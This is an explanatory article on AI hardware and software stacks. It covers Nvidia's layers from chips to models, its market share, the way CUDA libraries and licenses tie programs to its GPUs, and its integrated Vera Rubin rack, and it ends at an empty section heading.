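# How AI chip makers bundle hardware, software libraries and models

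## What is an AI stack, and who sells one?

An AI stack is the hardware and software needed to build and run artificial intelligence models, arranged in layers with chips at the bottom and finished models at the top. Developers use a stack for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question typed into a chatbot.

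An organization can get each layer from a different supplier, but the largest makers of AI chips now offer several layers together. Nvidia, an American company whose chips provide more than half of the world's AI computing power, also sells complete racks of equipment and the links that join chips. It develops software and AI models too, which it mostly gives away. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also offer stacks, which differ in how many layers they cover and who can buy them.

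### The layers, from bottom to top

1. An accelerator is a chip that does the large matrix calculations of AI quickly. (A matrix is a table of numbers. A model stores its parameters in matrices, and most of its work consists of multiplying them.) Nvidia's accelerators are GPUs, or graphics processing units, a type of chip that first served to draw video-game images. The newest is Rubin.
2. Links between chips carry data from one accelerator to another, since a large model does not fit on a single chip. Nvidia's is NVLink.
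3. The compiler translates a program into the instructions of a particular chip, and the driver loads those instructions and starts them. Nvidia supplies both for CUDA, its system for programming its GPUs.
4. A numerical library is a collection of kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Engineers tune the kernels for particular chips. Nvidia's cuBLAS is an example.
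5. A framework lets developers write models without writing kernels. PyTorch is the best known.
6. Serving software takes in requests from many users and schedules them on the accelerators. vLLM, an open-source program, does this for language models.
7. The models themselves come next. Nvidia's Nemotron models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.
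8. A model-sharing site is where developers publish models and find other people's. The leading one is Hugging Face.

Answering a single chatbot question uses nearly all of these. The serving software groups the question with other users' questions to keep the chips busy, and passes the group to the model. The framework breaks the model's work into a sequence of operations and calls the numerical library for each. The library supplies a kernel that suits the machine's chip, and the driver starts it. If the model spans several chips, each chip computes its part, and the chips exchange partial results over the links before the next operation begins. The full sequence produces one token, a word or piece of a word, and then runs again for the next.

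Changing a layer near the top of the stack is fairly easy. An operator who wants another model can often download one from Hugging Face and keep the same serving software. Changing the accelerator is harder because the kernels, compiler and driver are all specific to one type of chip, so the operator has to replace them too.

Nvidia has a product at almost every layer. At GTC, its developer conference, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, announced 170 libraries and "maybe 40 models", according to *Nvidia GTC 2026*, Constellation Research's review of the event's software announcements. He called the libraries the company's "crown jewels". The main gap is the framework. PyTorch, for example, began at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and an industry foundation now manages it. At the top of the stack, Nvidia has agreed to acquire Hugging Face, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevétel* (2026),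 a Hungarian report on Nvidia's latest results.

### Nvidia's size and market share

In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. Its data center business, which sells accelerators, networking equipment and complete systems, accounted for $107.6 billion. Gross margin was 74.8%, so Nvidia kept about $75 of every $100 of sales after paying to make its products. Operating expenses, which include research and software development, were $9.2 billion, and operating income was $77.5 billion. Nvidia made its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive when Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and Kress presented these results in that role.

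Nvidia's data center revenue for the whole fiscal year to January 2025 was $115.3 billion, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Nvidia now earns nearly that much in one quarter. Accelerators and the systems around them, which Nvidia reports as "compute", made up $102.3 billion of that year's total, and networking made up the other $13.0 billion, or 11%. In the first three quarters of the next fiscal year, networking made up $20.4 billion of $131.4 billion, or nearly 16%, so this second layer of the stack was growing faster than compute, the first. These figures do not list software separately.

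Estimating Nvidia's share of all accelerators is harder, because most makers do not publish how many they sell. The broadest public estimate also comes from Epoch AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers five makers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and converts their chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a data center GPU that Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure. Amazon's Trainium2 accelerator counts as about two thirds of an H100.

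Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the total on this scale, and that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. The estimate covers chips that the makers have sold or deployed since 2022, so the percentage is a share of accumulated computing capacity, not of money or the latest quarter's sales.

A chip maker's share of computing capacity can differ greatly from its share of spending. Nvidia sells to outside customers at a high margin, while Amazon builds Trainium for its own data centers and pays something close to cost. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the unit cost of a Trainium2 at about $4,000 and the price of an H100 at more than $20,000. One H100-equivalent of capacity then costs Amazon about $6,000 in its own chips and at least $20,000 in Nvidia's. If Nvidia supplied 60 of every 100 H100-equivalents at $20,000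 each and Amazon supplied the other 40 at $6,000, Nvidia would have 60% of the capacity and 83% of the spending. Much higher estimates of Nvidia's market share can therefore be compatible with Epoch AI's, as long as they count revenue.

The estimate is also rough. You and colleagues work from revenue and guessed average prices for Nvidia and AMD. For Google, they start from the revenue of Broadcom, which handles the physical design of Google's TPUs and has them manufactured. For Amazon, they rely largely on the size of two data center campuses to estimate 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips. The dataset also leaves out smaller chip makers, which slightly raises Nvidia's share. Peak speed also doesn't measure how much work a chip gets done. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that networking, memory, cooling and software increasingly determine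 the useful output of a large installation. If Nvidia's software keeps its chips closer to their peak than rival software does, a count of peak speeds understates Nvidia's position.

Google has gained ground since January 2026. The computing capacity of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about an eighth of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted for all five makers combined when it opened the dataset. Nvidia's revenue rose 20% in a roughly matching quarter, so Google's capacity was probably growing faster. The comparison is inexact, partly because newer Nvidia chips deliver more computing power per dollar.

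Nvidia still leads by a wide margin in revenue. Broadcom's sales of AI chips, which include networking parts and accelerators for several customers, were $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. That is less than a sixth of Nvidia's data center revenue. You and colleagues consider AMD arguably Nvidia's largest competitor in chips that are not custom-made for one company. AMD earned a little over $5 billion from its AI accelerators in 2024, about a twentieth of Nvidia's compute revenue for nearly the same period.

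Large customers can also be rivals. Epoch AI found that at the end of 2025 Google owned more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its own TPUs. But Google is also a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centers, and its cloud customers ask for Nvidia chips as well as TPUs. According to Blackwood, Google Cloud is among the companies already running racks of Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

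Many of Nvidia's challengers concentrate on inference, where a customer runs one finished model repeatedly and needs fewer kinds of kernel. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as extending from training into inference. This can't be checked against Nvidia's accounts because, as Blackwood notes, the company does not report training and inference revenue separately.

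### Complements, switching costs and bundles

A company that earns nearly all its money from hardware has a good reason to write free software, because each is worth more to a customer who also has the other. An accelerator without kernels is of little use to most buyers, and a better library lets the same chip finish more work in an hour, which makes buyers willing to pay more per chip or buy more chips. Huang made a version of this argument at GTC, where, according to Constellation Research, he credited CUDA's wide range of uses with giving installed GPUs a long useful life. At a gross margin of about 75%, a dollar that Nvidia spends on a free library pays for itself once the library brings in $1.34 of additional chip sales, while a software company with no chips to sell has to recover that dollar some other way.

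Good software can also make a supplier harder to leave. A switching cost is the money, time and performance a customer loses by changing supplier. Suppose a rival offers a company the same nominal capacity for $10 million less than Nvidia. Rewriting and testing the company's programs would take $4 million of engineers' time, and the new programs would run slowly enough that the company would need $7 million of extra chips. Switching would cost $11 million in total, so the company stays with Nvidia, which could charge up to that much more than the rival before this customer had a reason to move. A library that saves engineers months of work today may raise the switching cost later, because the programs they write with it depend on it.

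People use "bundling" for several different practices, and the differences matter in economics and law. Strictly, bundling means selling several products together, whether or not customers can also buy each one alone. The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a bundle because it combines processors, memory and networking in a single rack. Tying means selling one product only on condition that the buyer also takes another. Nvidia would be tying if it refused to sell GPUs to anyone who did not also buy its network switches. The usual worry about tying is foreclosure, which means denying rivals the customers or inputs they need to compete. A rival switch maker could lose its market this way even if its switches were no worse than Nvidia's.

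Other products work well together, but the customer can take one without the other. One example is Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source program for spreading inference work over many GPUs. Constellation Research reports that Nvidia has been building Dynamo's features into vLLM and other programs that Nvidia does not own. No contract requires GPU buyers to use Dynamo. Nvidia credits it with raising the inference performance of Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, by up to seven times. That is the company's own best case, and typical gains are presumably smaller. But if the gain is anywhere near that size, few buyers will decline the software, and a rival chip without an equivalent is at a large disadvantage. Free, optional software can therefore have some of the effects of a tie without being one, and a good part of the dispute over Nvidia's conduct is about how to treat such cases.

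### Two meanings of "industrial strategy"

Writers on AI stacks use "industrial strategy" in two senses. One is a company's plan to control several layers of the stack, so that success in one supports sales in another. Constellation Research reads Nvidia's GTC announcements this way and expects the company to become "the operating system for AI workloads". The Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia presented at the same event, fits this description. Its members, including the French developer Mistral AI and the search company Perplexity, are to build open models together and train them on Nvidia's cloud service.

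The other meaning is a state's plan to promote or own certain layers within its borders. A government may subsidize chip factories, buy from domestic suppliers, take shares in a company, or restrict what foreigners can buy. The two kinds of strategy can overlap. The coalition's declared aims include "sovereignty", which governments use to mean not depending on another country's technology, although its members would use Nvidia's machines to reach that goal.

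China is the clearest case of state policy changing who sells accelerators. US export controls limit which chips Nvidia may ship there. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data center AI chips fell to 34%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in those six months, 44% fewer than a year before. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, and took 28% of the market. Nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

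These shares appear to count chips regardless of how powerful each one is, so the 34% is not comparable with Epoch AI's 60%. IDC also did not specify which Nvidia products it included. Huang repeatedly complained that the controls had forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. By IDC's count, Huawei had not fully taken over that market by mid-2026, since Nvidia shipped more accelerators in China than Huawei did.

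## How do software libraries tie a program to one maker's chips?

A developer who writes a model in PyTorch may never mention an Nvidia library, yet on an Nvidia GPU the program calls one for nearly every large calculation. Other chip makers can replace some of the software between the program and the chip without the developer changing any code, but they have to rebuild other parts from scratch. Following one matrix multiplication from the top of the software to the bottom shows which parts are which.

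### One multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

Suppose an Nvidia GPU's memory holds two matrices, A and B, and a PyTorch program reaches the line `C = A @ B`, which multiplies them.

1. PyTorch has several versions of each operation for different kinds of hardware. Its dispatcher checks which device holds A and B and looks up the version for that device. During training PyTorch also records the multiplication, because it later works backward through the record to calculate how each parameter should change. Replacing Nvidia is easy at this step. PyTorch is open source, and any chip maker can register its own versions of the operations. AMD's build of PyTorch even accepts "cuda" as the name of the device, so the same line runs unchanged on an AMD GPU.
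2. The Nvidia version calls cuBLAS and passes it the size, number format and memory address of each matrix. (For some other operations, such as the convolutions in image models, PyTorch calls cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks.) cuBLAS covers all 152 routines of BLAS, a long-established standard for matrix and vector arithmetic, according to *AIPS BOOM* (2026), an unofficial wiki of Nvidia software. Anyone may write a library to that standard, and AMD has done so. Nvidia has also added routines that the standard lacks, which a rival has to imitate one by one.
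3. cuBLAS contains many kernels for the same multiplication and picks one that suits the chip and the matrices. Programmers who want more control can use cuBLASLt, one of Nvidia's additions, to get a list of candidate kernels and choose for themselves. These kernels work only on Nvidia's chips, so a rival must write its own set.
4. Engineers write most kernels in CUDA C++, an extended form of the C++ language. The compiler turns them into PTX, an instruction set for a generic Nvidia GPU that does not exist as hardware, and then into the machine code of a real chip. A CUDA program can carry both forms. If the GPU is newer than the program, the driver translates the PTX into the new chip's machine code. A rival can enter here as well, by translating PTX for its own chips. The open-source project ZLUDA does this, though Nvidia's license restricts the practice.
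5. The driver copies the machine code to the GPU and starts the kernel, and the GPU computes C and leaves it in its own memory. A driver works only with the chips beneath it, so a rival replaces this layer by selling its own chip and driver together.

A program that uses only high-level operations such as `A @ B` therefore depends on Nvidia only to the extent that other makers' libraries are slower or lack an operation it needs. The dependence is much stronger when a team writes its own kernels in CUDA C++, because it must change that code before the program can run on other makers' chips. In *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers*, Peddie (2026) writes that CUDA raises switching costs for these teams in particular, and advises technology managers to find out which of their programs call CUDA.

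Software libraries tie a program to a chip design more than to a company. In late 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs a different kind of inference chip called the LPU, and Nvidia now sells LPUs to work beside its GPUs. Every calculation on an LPU must be precisely scheduled, which Groq's own compiler does. According to Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20*, Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice-president who led the creation of CUDA, said in 2026 that the company meant to open LPU programming to customers but had not yet explained how, or whether it would do so through CUDA.

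### What tuning is worth

If A and B are 4,096 by 4,096, each of the 16.8 million entries of C is a sum of 4,096 products. The multiplication takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, multiplications and additions. A chip with a peak of 60 trillion operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do with 32-bit numbers, would need 2.3 milliseconds at full speed. Real kernels run below the peak. One that reaches 80% of it takes 2.9 milliseconds, and one that reaches 20% takes 11.5.

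With these illustrative percentages, a company that needs 100 chips with the better kernel would need 400 with the worse one. At $20,000 a chip, the extra 300 would cost $6 million.

Much of the lost time is spent waiting for data. The simplest kernel would fetch two numbers from the GPU's main memory for each of 69 billion multiplications. At four bytes per number, that is 550 billion bytes, which a memory delivering 3 trillion bytes a second would take 183 milliseconds to supply, over 60 times as long as the arithmetic. Engineers avoid this by cutting the matrices into tiles, blocks that fit in the small, fast memory on the chip. With tiles of 256 by 256, the chip uses each number 256 times per fetch. The traffic falls to about 2.1 billion bytes, which takes 0.7 milliseconds, and the transfers can run while the arithmetic units work on earlier tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip's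 fast memory and arithmetic units, so engineers have to find it again for each new design.

A kernel's speed also depends on the order of the numbers in memory, because a GPU fetches neighboring numbers together. A kernel that reads along the rows runs fast if each row occupies consecutive addresses, and slowly if each column does. A good library has kernels for both arrangements and rules for choosing among them. The rules can be wrong. Nvidia's release notes for *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* list a case in an earlier version where cuBLASLt recommended slower kernels than it should have when the matrices were stored in row order.

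Low-precision formats store each number in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory traffic to a quarter and lets the chip do many more operations a second. Using fewer bits adds rounding error, which engineers limit by attaching a scaling factor to each small group of numbers, as in Nvidia's own four-bit format, NVFP4. Scientists often need 64-bit numbers, for which AI chips have few circuits, so the cuBLAS library can build each 64-bit multiplication from many lower-precision ones. Nvidia gives a top speed of 175 trillion 64-bit operations a second for this method on its B200 GPU, about four times what the chip's own 64-bit circuits can do.

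The last technique is fusion. Models usually follow a matrix multiplication with smaller steps, such as adding a constant to each entry and setting negative entries to zero. If each step has its own kernel, each kernel reads C from main memory and writes it back. A fused kernel does all the steps while the numbers are still in fast memory.

Library updates can make chips that customers already own much faster at some operations. Nvidia extended a kernel in CUDA 13.3 Update 1, which made multiplying a symmetric matrix by a vector 1.3 times as fast on average and up to 5.9 times as fast. For CUDA 13.1, Nvidia advertised speeds up to four times higher for groups of small multiplications. Such multiplications matter for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

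At Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026, Buck described a larger effort in which 400 Nvidia software engineers spent four months on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. They made 38 major optimizations, including fused kernels and better ways of dividing the work among GPUs. Computer Weekly reports that the model then ran four times as fast on the same hardware. That matches the gap between 20% and 80% of peak, but the two aren't quite equivalent because part of the gain came from switching to NVFP4. The speedup figure is also Nvidia's own, and a slow starting point would inflate it.

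The effort came to about 133 engineer-years. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, that is $53 million, a small sum for Nvidia and one that AMD could afford too. Buck added that 95% of the optimizations apply to other models, which spreads the cost over more models. So tuning for a few famous models should not keep a determined rival out, and some evidence supports this. Peddie reports that in the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, AMD's MI355X came within about 5% to 6% of the B200 on two language-model tasks.

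The breadth of Nvidia's libraries is probably harder for rivals to match. Its CUDA-X collection has more than 1,000 libraries, for work as varied as drug discovery and financial modeling, and many of them presumably have too few customers for a rival to recover the cost of copying them.

A rival's kernels also have to be correct. Nvidia's release notes list multiplications that return wrong numbers for particular combinations of chip, number format and matrix size. In CUDA 13.4 Update 1, Nvidia fixed an error that had been in cuBLAS since CUDA 12.6 Update 2, and warned of another, not yet fixed, that affects Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Nvidia still makes such mistakes after two decades, so a newer library is likely to have some too, and a cautious customer will want to test for them before switching.

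### Communication, serving and debugging tools

A model that spans several GPUs needs software to combine their partial results. On Nvidia hardware this is usually NCCL, a library of collective operations, which a group of GPUs carries out together. The most important in training is the all-reduce. Each GPU calculates from its own share of the data how the parameters should change, and the all-reduce adds up these results and gives every GPU the total.

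The multiplication above shows why the quality of this library matters. If four GPUs each compute a quarter of C at 80% of peak, the arithmetic takes 0.7 milliseconds instead of 2.9. But if every GPU needs all of C for the next step, each must receive the other three quarters, about 50 million bytes. That takes another 0.5 milliseconds over a link that carries 100 billion bytes a second, so four GPUs finish only about 2.3 times as fast as one. A library that routes the data badly, or makes the GPUs wait when they could be computing, would reduce that speedup further. NCCL's advantage comes partly from Nvidia's knowledge of its own network hardware. PyTorch can use other makers' communication libraries in its place.

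Serving tools create a looser tie. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's program for running language models quickly, adds new requests to a batch while earlier ones are still running and manages the cache of intermediate results from text the model has already read. Nvidia's Dynamo can use different GPUs to read prompts and write answers, and it can send a follow-up question to a GPU that still has the earlier conversation in its cache. A company that uses these tools builds its monitoring and scaling rules around them, and would have to redo that work to switch to another maker's chips.

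Changing chips costs less for operators who use vLLM, because it also runs on other makers' chips and they can keep their serving software. Constellation Research reports that Nvidia is building techniques from TensorRT-LLM, along with Dynamo's features, into vLLM and similar programs such as SGLang. Operators who switch may lose some speed, since Nvidia has an incentive to make its contributions work best on its own GPUs.

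Engineers who write kernels also depend on debugging and profiling tools. CUDA-GDB lets them step through a program as it runs on the GPU, Nsight Compute measures where a kernel loses time, and Compute Sanitizer checks for kernels that read memory they shouldn't. Other makers have their own debuggers and profilers, but an engineer who moves to another chip has to learn them when the old kernels no longer work and the new ones are still slow.

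### Twenty years of code and training

Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 and released the first full version in 2007. Before then, scientists who wanted to calculate on a GPU generally had to learn graphics programming and write their problem as instructions for drawing an image. Buck's team changed the widely used C language as little as possible, so that programmers could keep most of their code and move only the demanding part to the GPU. Nvidia put CUDA in every GPU it made, including gaming cards. Buck says the project cost billions and earned nothing for ten years.

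Nvidia's chips had their first great success in AI in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition competition with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two Nvidia gaming cards. No standard library supplied the kernels they needed, so they wrote their own in CUDA. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of ready-made kernels for the same kind of network, which let later researchers get comparable speed without writing their own. The library made neural networks much easier to work with, but it ran only on Nvidia GPUs, and the frameworks researchers used came to rely on it.

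Nvidia also works to keep old programs running. A program compiled with one version of CUDA still runs on later drivers, and PTX lets it run on later chips. Buck claims that CUDA 1.0 code for an early gaming card runs on the new Vera Rubin system "a million times faster". Moving to new Nvidia hardware therefore takes little engineering time, while switching to another maker means checking and perhaps rewriting years of accumulated code.

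In the license for its developer tools, Nvidia reserves the right to make changes that break older programs. Even if an old program runs on a new chip, it may not run well, because the kernels for that chip come later. For example, cuBLAS gained support for Rubin only with CUDA 13.4.

Many programmers have learned only CUDA for GPUs. Nvidia trains them through online tutorials, conferences and its Deep Learning Institute. It put the number of CUDA developers at 6 million in *20 Years of CUDA*, at its 2026 GTC conference, and at more than 11 million in November. The number can hardly have grown that much in a few months, so Nvidia has probably changed what it counts. Even the lower figure means an employer can hire experienced CUDA programmers more easily than people who know a rival's system.

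AI coding agents may weaken this tie, though Buck argues that they are speeding up the adoption of CUDA because they write and optimize CUDA kernels and can draw on Nvidia's many libraries. Agents probably do know CUDA best, since more public code exists for it than for any rival. But a company that can have an agent write its kernels no longer needs to find people trained on a particular chip, and it could have the agent write AMD kernels too.

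### What Nvidia's licenses forbid

Nvidia gives its software away but restricts how it can be used. According to Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), the user license for the CUDA toolkit, developers may use the toolkit only to build applications for systems with Nvidia GPUs. They may not reverse engineer the toolkit. They also may not reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble its output, which includes compiled programs such as PTX and machine code, in order to translate it for another maker's hardware.

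The license that comes with CUDA 11.6 and later versions has a clause banning the use of translation layers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that the clause was not in the license files for 11.4 and 11.5, and suggests that the likely targets were ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers.

The clause applies to compiled output, not the source code that developers write, and under the license, developers own their applications. A company can rewrite its CUDA source code for AMD chips, or run it through another maker's conversion tool, without decompiling anything. The clause matters most to people who have only the compiled program, such as the customers of a commercial software vendor.

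Its legal force is also uncertain. Nvidia publishes a specification of PTX, so a defendant could argue that reading PTX is not reverse engineering. European Union law also voids contract terms that forbid decompiling when it is indispensable for making an independent program work with another. Still, a large company may avoid a translation layer because of the uncertainty alone.

Another restriction keeps cheap cards out of data centers. GeForce gaming cards run CUDA and cost a small fraction of what Nvidia charges for a data center GPU, but they need a driver. Under its February 2025 driver license, Nvidia allows GeForce and Titan software only on cards the user owns, and not in data centers. The agreement does not define a data center, so it is unclear whether a university with a room full of gaming cards has one. A separate Nvidia license for GeForce software includes an exception for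 blockchain processing, but the 2025 agreement does not. The rule helps Nvidia sell similar technology to gamers and cloud companies at very different prices.

Nvidia may also end the CUDA license of a user who joins a legal proceeding against it over the toolkit. The driver license ends automatically in a legal dispute over the driver, and the user must then destroy all copies. Taken literally, these terms would force a company that sued over the driver to stop using its Nvidia GPUs. Large customers may well have negotiated other terms, and Nvidia invites organizations that need different distribution rights to contact it.

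### Which parts are open source

Nvidia publishes far more source code than these licenses might suggest. It counts over 1,400 open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, including NCCL, TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo. CUTLASS, a set of templates for writing fast matrix-multiplication kernels, is also open, as is the part of Nvidia's Linux driver that runs inside the operating system's core. Some pieces of the CUDA toolkit have open licenses too, such as CUDA-GDB and Thrust, a library for sorting and similar tasks.

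Nvidia's page of open projects does not feature cuBLAS or cuDNN, the libraries at the center of the traced multiplication. cuBLAS comes as compiled files, which developers may ship with their applications but may not reverse-engineer. The same is true of the CUDA runtime, the optimizing compiler library and the part of the driver that translates PTX. An outsider can therefore inspect the code that passes data between GPUs, but not the code that chooses and runs the standard kernels.

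Publishing a library's source code helps rivals most when they can adapt it. AMD based its communication library, RCCL, on Nvidia's NCCL, so it didn't have to design one from scratch, and programs written for NCCL can move to RCCL with few changes. CUTLASS is less directly useful to rivals. Their engineers can study how it divides a matrix multiplication into tiles, but its templates produce CUDA kernels that use instructions only Nvidia's GPUs have. Nvidia doesn't publish the source code of cuBLAS, so rivals have to find fast methods for their own chips by experiment.

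## Why do chip makers sell whole racks and networks?

The largest models do not fit on one accelerator. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least two, and in practice more, because the chips also need room for intermediate results. Training takes roughly 10 bytes per parameter, because the chips must also hold the latest proposed change to each parameter and running averages of past changes. That comes to 10,000 gigabytes, the memory of about 35 GPUs.

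Time is a tighter limit. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one Rubin GPU about 90 years at its top training speed of 35,000 trillion operations a second.

### How the chips exchange data

Engineers usually split a model in several ways at once, and each way creates a different kind of traffic between chips. When groups of chips train copies of the model on different data, they combine their results with an all-reduce. When several chips share one matrix multiplication, they often need an all-gather, which gives every chip the full answer. When the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model are on different chips, the chips need an all-to-all, in which each chip sends different data to every other chip.

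A group of 72 GPUs can run an all-reduce by passing data around a ring. Each GPU cuts its list of proposed changes into 72 pieces and passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes on the sum. After 71 rounds the ring has a complete total for every piece, and after 71 more every GPU has all the totals. By then each GPU has sent almost twice as much data as its list contains.

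For a list of 8 gigabytes, that is about 16 gigabytes. NVLink 6, the current version, carries 1.8 trillion bytes a second in each direction, so the transfer takes about 9 milliseconds. The network cards between racks carry about 200 billion bytes a second per GPU, so the same transfer takes 79 milliseconds. Engineers therefore keep the heaviest traffic among GPUs that share fast links, and want those groups to be large.

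Slow links also limit how much faster chips speed up training. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds, with 70 spent on calculation and 30 on communication. A chip that calculates twice as fast cuts the step to 65 milliseconds, making it only 1.54 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the links as well would cut it to 50 milliseconds. In general, if communication takes a share *c* of the step and the new chip calculates *s* times as fast, the speedup is 1 / (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*s*). When communication takes 30% of the step, even an infinitely fast chip could make it only about 3.3 times as fast.

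The example assumes that the chips never calculate and communicate at the same time. Good software overlaps the two, which hides some of the communication delay. With perfect overlap, the first doubling of chip speed would halve the total time, because the 35 milliseconds of calculation would still take longer than the 30 milliseconds of communication, but a second doubling would save very little time.

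Even in Nvidia's own upgrades, it is hard for links to keep up with chips. From Blackwell to Rubin, peak training speed rose by a factor of 3.5 while NVLink's speed only doubled, according to figures in Nvidia's technical description. In the example, a step would shrink from 100 milliseconds to 35, making it 2.9 times as fast. A company that made only chips would depend on other companies' networks for much of the value of each new generation.

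### The Mellanox purchase and networking revenue

Nvidia introduced NVLink in 2016 to connect chips within a server, but it had little of its own to connect one server to another. In April 2020 it bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of network cards and switches, for about $7 billion. Mellanox was the main supplier of InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers. Nvidia's current network cards and its switches for connecting racks are all based on earlier Mellanox products.

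Nvidia reported networking revenue of $14.8 billion for the quarter that ended on April 26, 2026, three times as much as a year earlier and twice what it paid for Mellanox. Networking made up nearly 20% of data center revenue. Nvidia then began to divide its data center revenue by type of customer instead of by product. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said networking revenue had grown another 18% in the following quarter, which implies about $17.5 billion.

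Nvidia counts NVLink as networking, and customers get NVLink when they buy a rack, so not all of its networking revenue is money that customers chose to spend on a network. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports that Kress attributed the growth in networking revenue in late 2025 to NVLink in the Blackwell racks.

### What is in a Vera Rubin NVL72

The 72 GPUs in the rack can all exchange data directly at NVLink speed. Nvidia sells the rack as one machine, but customers can also buy some of its parts separately.

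| Part | What it does | Can a customer buy or replace it separately? |
|---|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs | Do the matrix calculations | Not in this rack. Nvidia also sells boards of eight for servers with Intel or AMD processors |
| 36 Vera CPUs | Prepare data, schedule work and lend the GPUs extra memory | Nvidia sells Vera alone, but this rack takes no other CPU |
| NVLink 6 switches | Connect the 72 GPUs | No |
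| ConnectX-9 network cards | Connect the GPUs to other racks | Yes, and a very large customer may design its own |
| BlueField-4 processors | Handle storage, security and network traffic | Yes, as with the network cards |
| Quantum InfiniBand or Spectrum Ethernet switches, outside the rack | Connect racks to each other | Yes. Several companies make Ethernet switches |
| Groq 3 LPX, a separate rack | Speeds up inference | Optional |

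A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's ordinary programs. Each Vera CPU serves two GPUs and has up to 1.5 trillion bytes of memory, about five times as much as a Rubin GPU. The CPU and GPUs share one set of memory addresses, so a GPU can keep data in the CPU's memory, such as the cache from a conversation that a user may resume. Nvidia is also shipping Vera alone to Oracle's cloud business and SpaceXAI, and Kress expected the company's CPU revenue to more than double in the next fiscal year.

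The LPX holds LPUs, the Groq-derived inference chips. They produce each user's answer faster than GPUs do, but GPUs are more efficient at serving many users at once. In August, Nvidia said that the LPX generated nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best system on a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The LPX's first customer was Nebius, a cloud company.

Buyers can therefore choose suppliers fairly freely outside the rack but hardly at all inside it. They had more choice in the previous decade, when a typical AI server held eight Nvidia GPUs, CPUs from Intel or AMD, and network cards of the buyer's choice. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* describes the new arrangement as a complete design that replaces separate decisions about computing, networking and security.

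### The engineering case

Speed and power both lead designers to build dense racks. Very fast electrical signals fade within a couple of meters of copper cable. Optical links reach farther, but the parts that convert electricity to light and back use a lot of power. Huang said in 2024 that copper saved about 20 kilowatts in the Blackwell version of the rack, which draws about 120 kilowatts. To use copper, Nvidia has to pack all 72 GPUs close together, and they produce so much heat in one cabinet that they need liquid cooling. The designer of the links therefore also has to make decisions about the cables, power supply and plumbing.

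Reliability is a second reason. If each GPU failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one about every 26 minutes. When one company has tested all the parts together, the operator can find faults faster and has one supplier to call. But in an integrated system, a fault in the shared links may affect many GPUs at once. The Information reported in January 2025 that early Blackwell racks overheated and had faulty connections between chips, and that large customers delayed orders.

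Installation has since become faster: hyperscalers put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). This fits the case for joint design, though some of the gain must come from practice, because Vera Rubin uses the third generation of the same rack design and customers had already learned to cool and power the earlier ones.

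The claimed performance gains are harder to attribute to the rack. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an outside write-up, labels each number as a specification, an Nvidia claim or its own hypothesis. According to the specifications, a Rubin GPU has five times Blackwell's peak inference speed, nearly three times its memory speed and twice its link speed. Nvidia says Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs to train a model, which is close to what the specifications suggest. Nvidia also promised ten times more inference work at a tenth of the cost per token, and by August 2026 it was claiming a 35-fold reduction in cost, probably with the LPX included. No single specification improves by nearly that much, so the rest must come from software, the added LPUs and Nvidia's choice of which model to run and how fast to answer.

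### The commercial case

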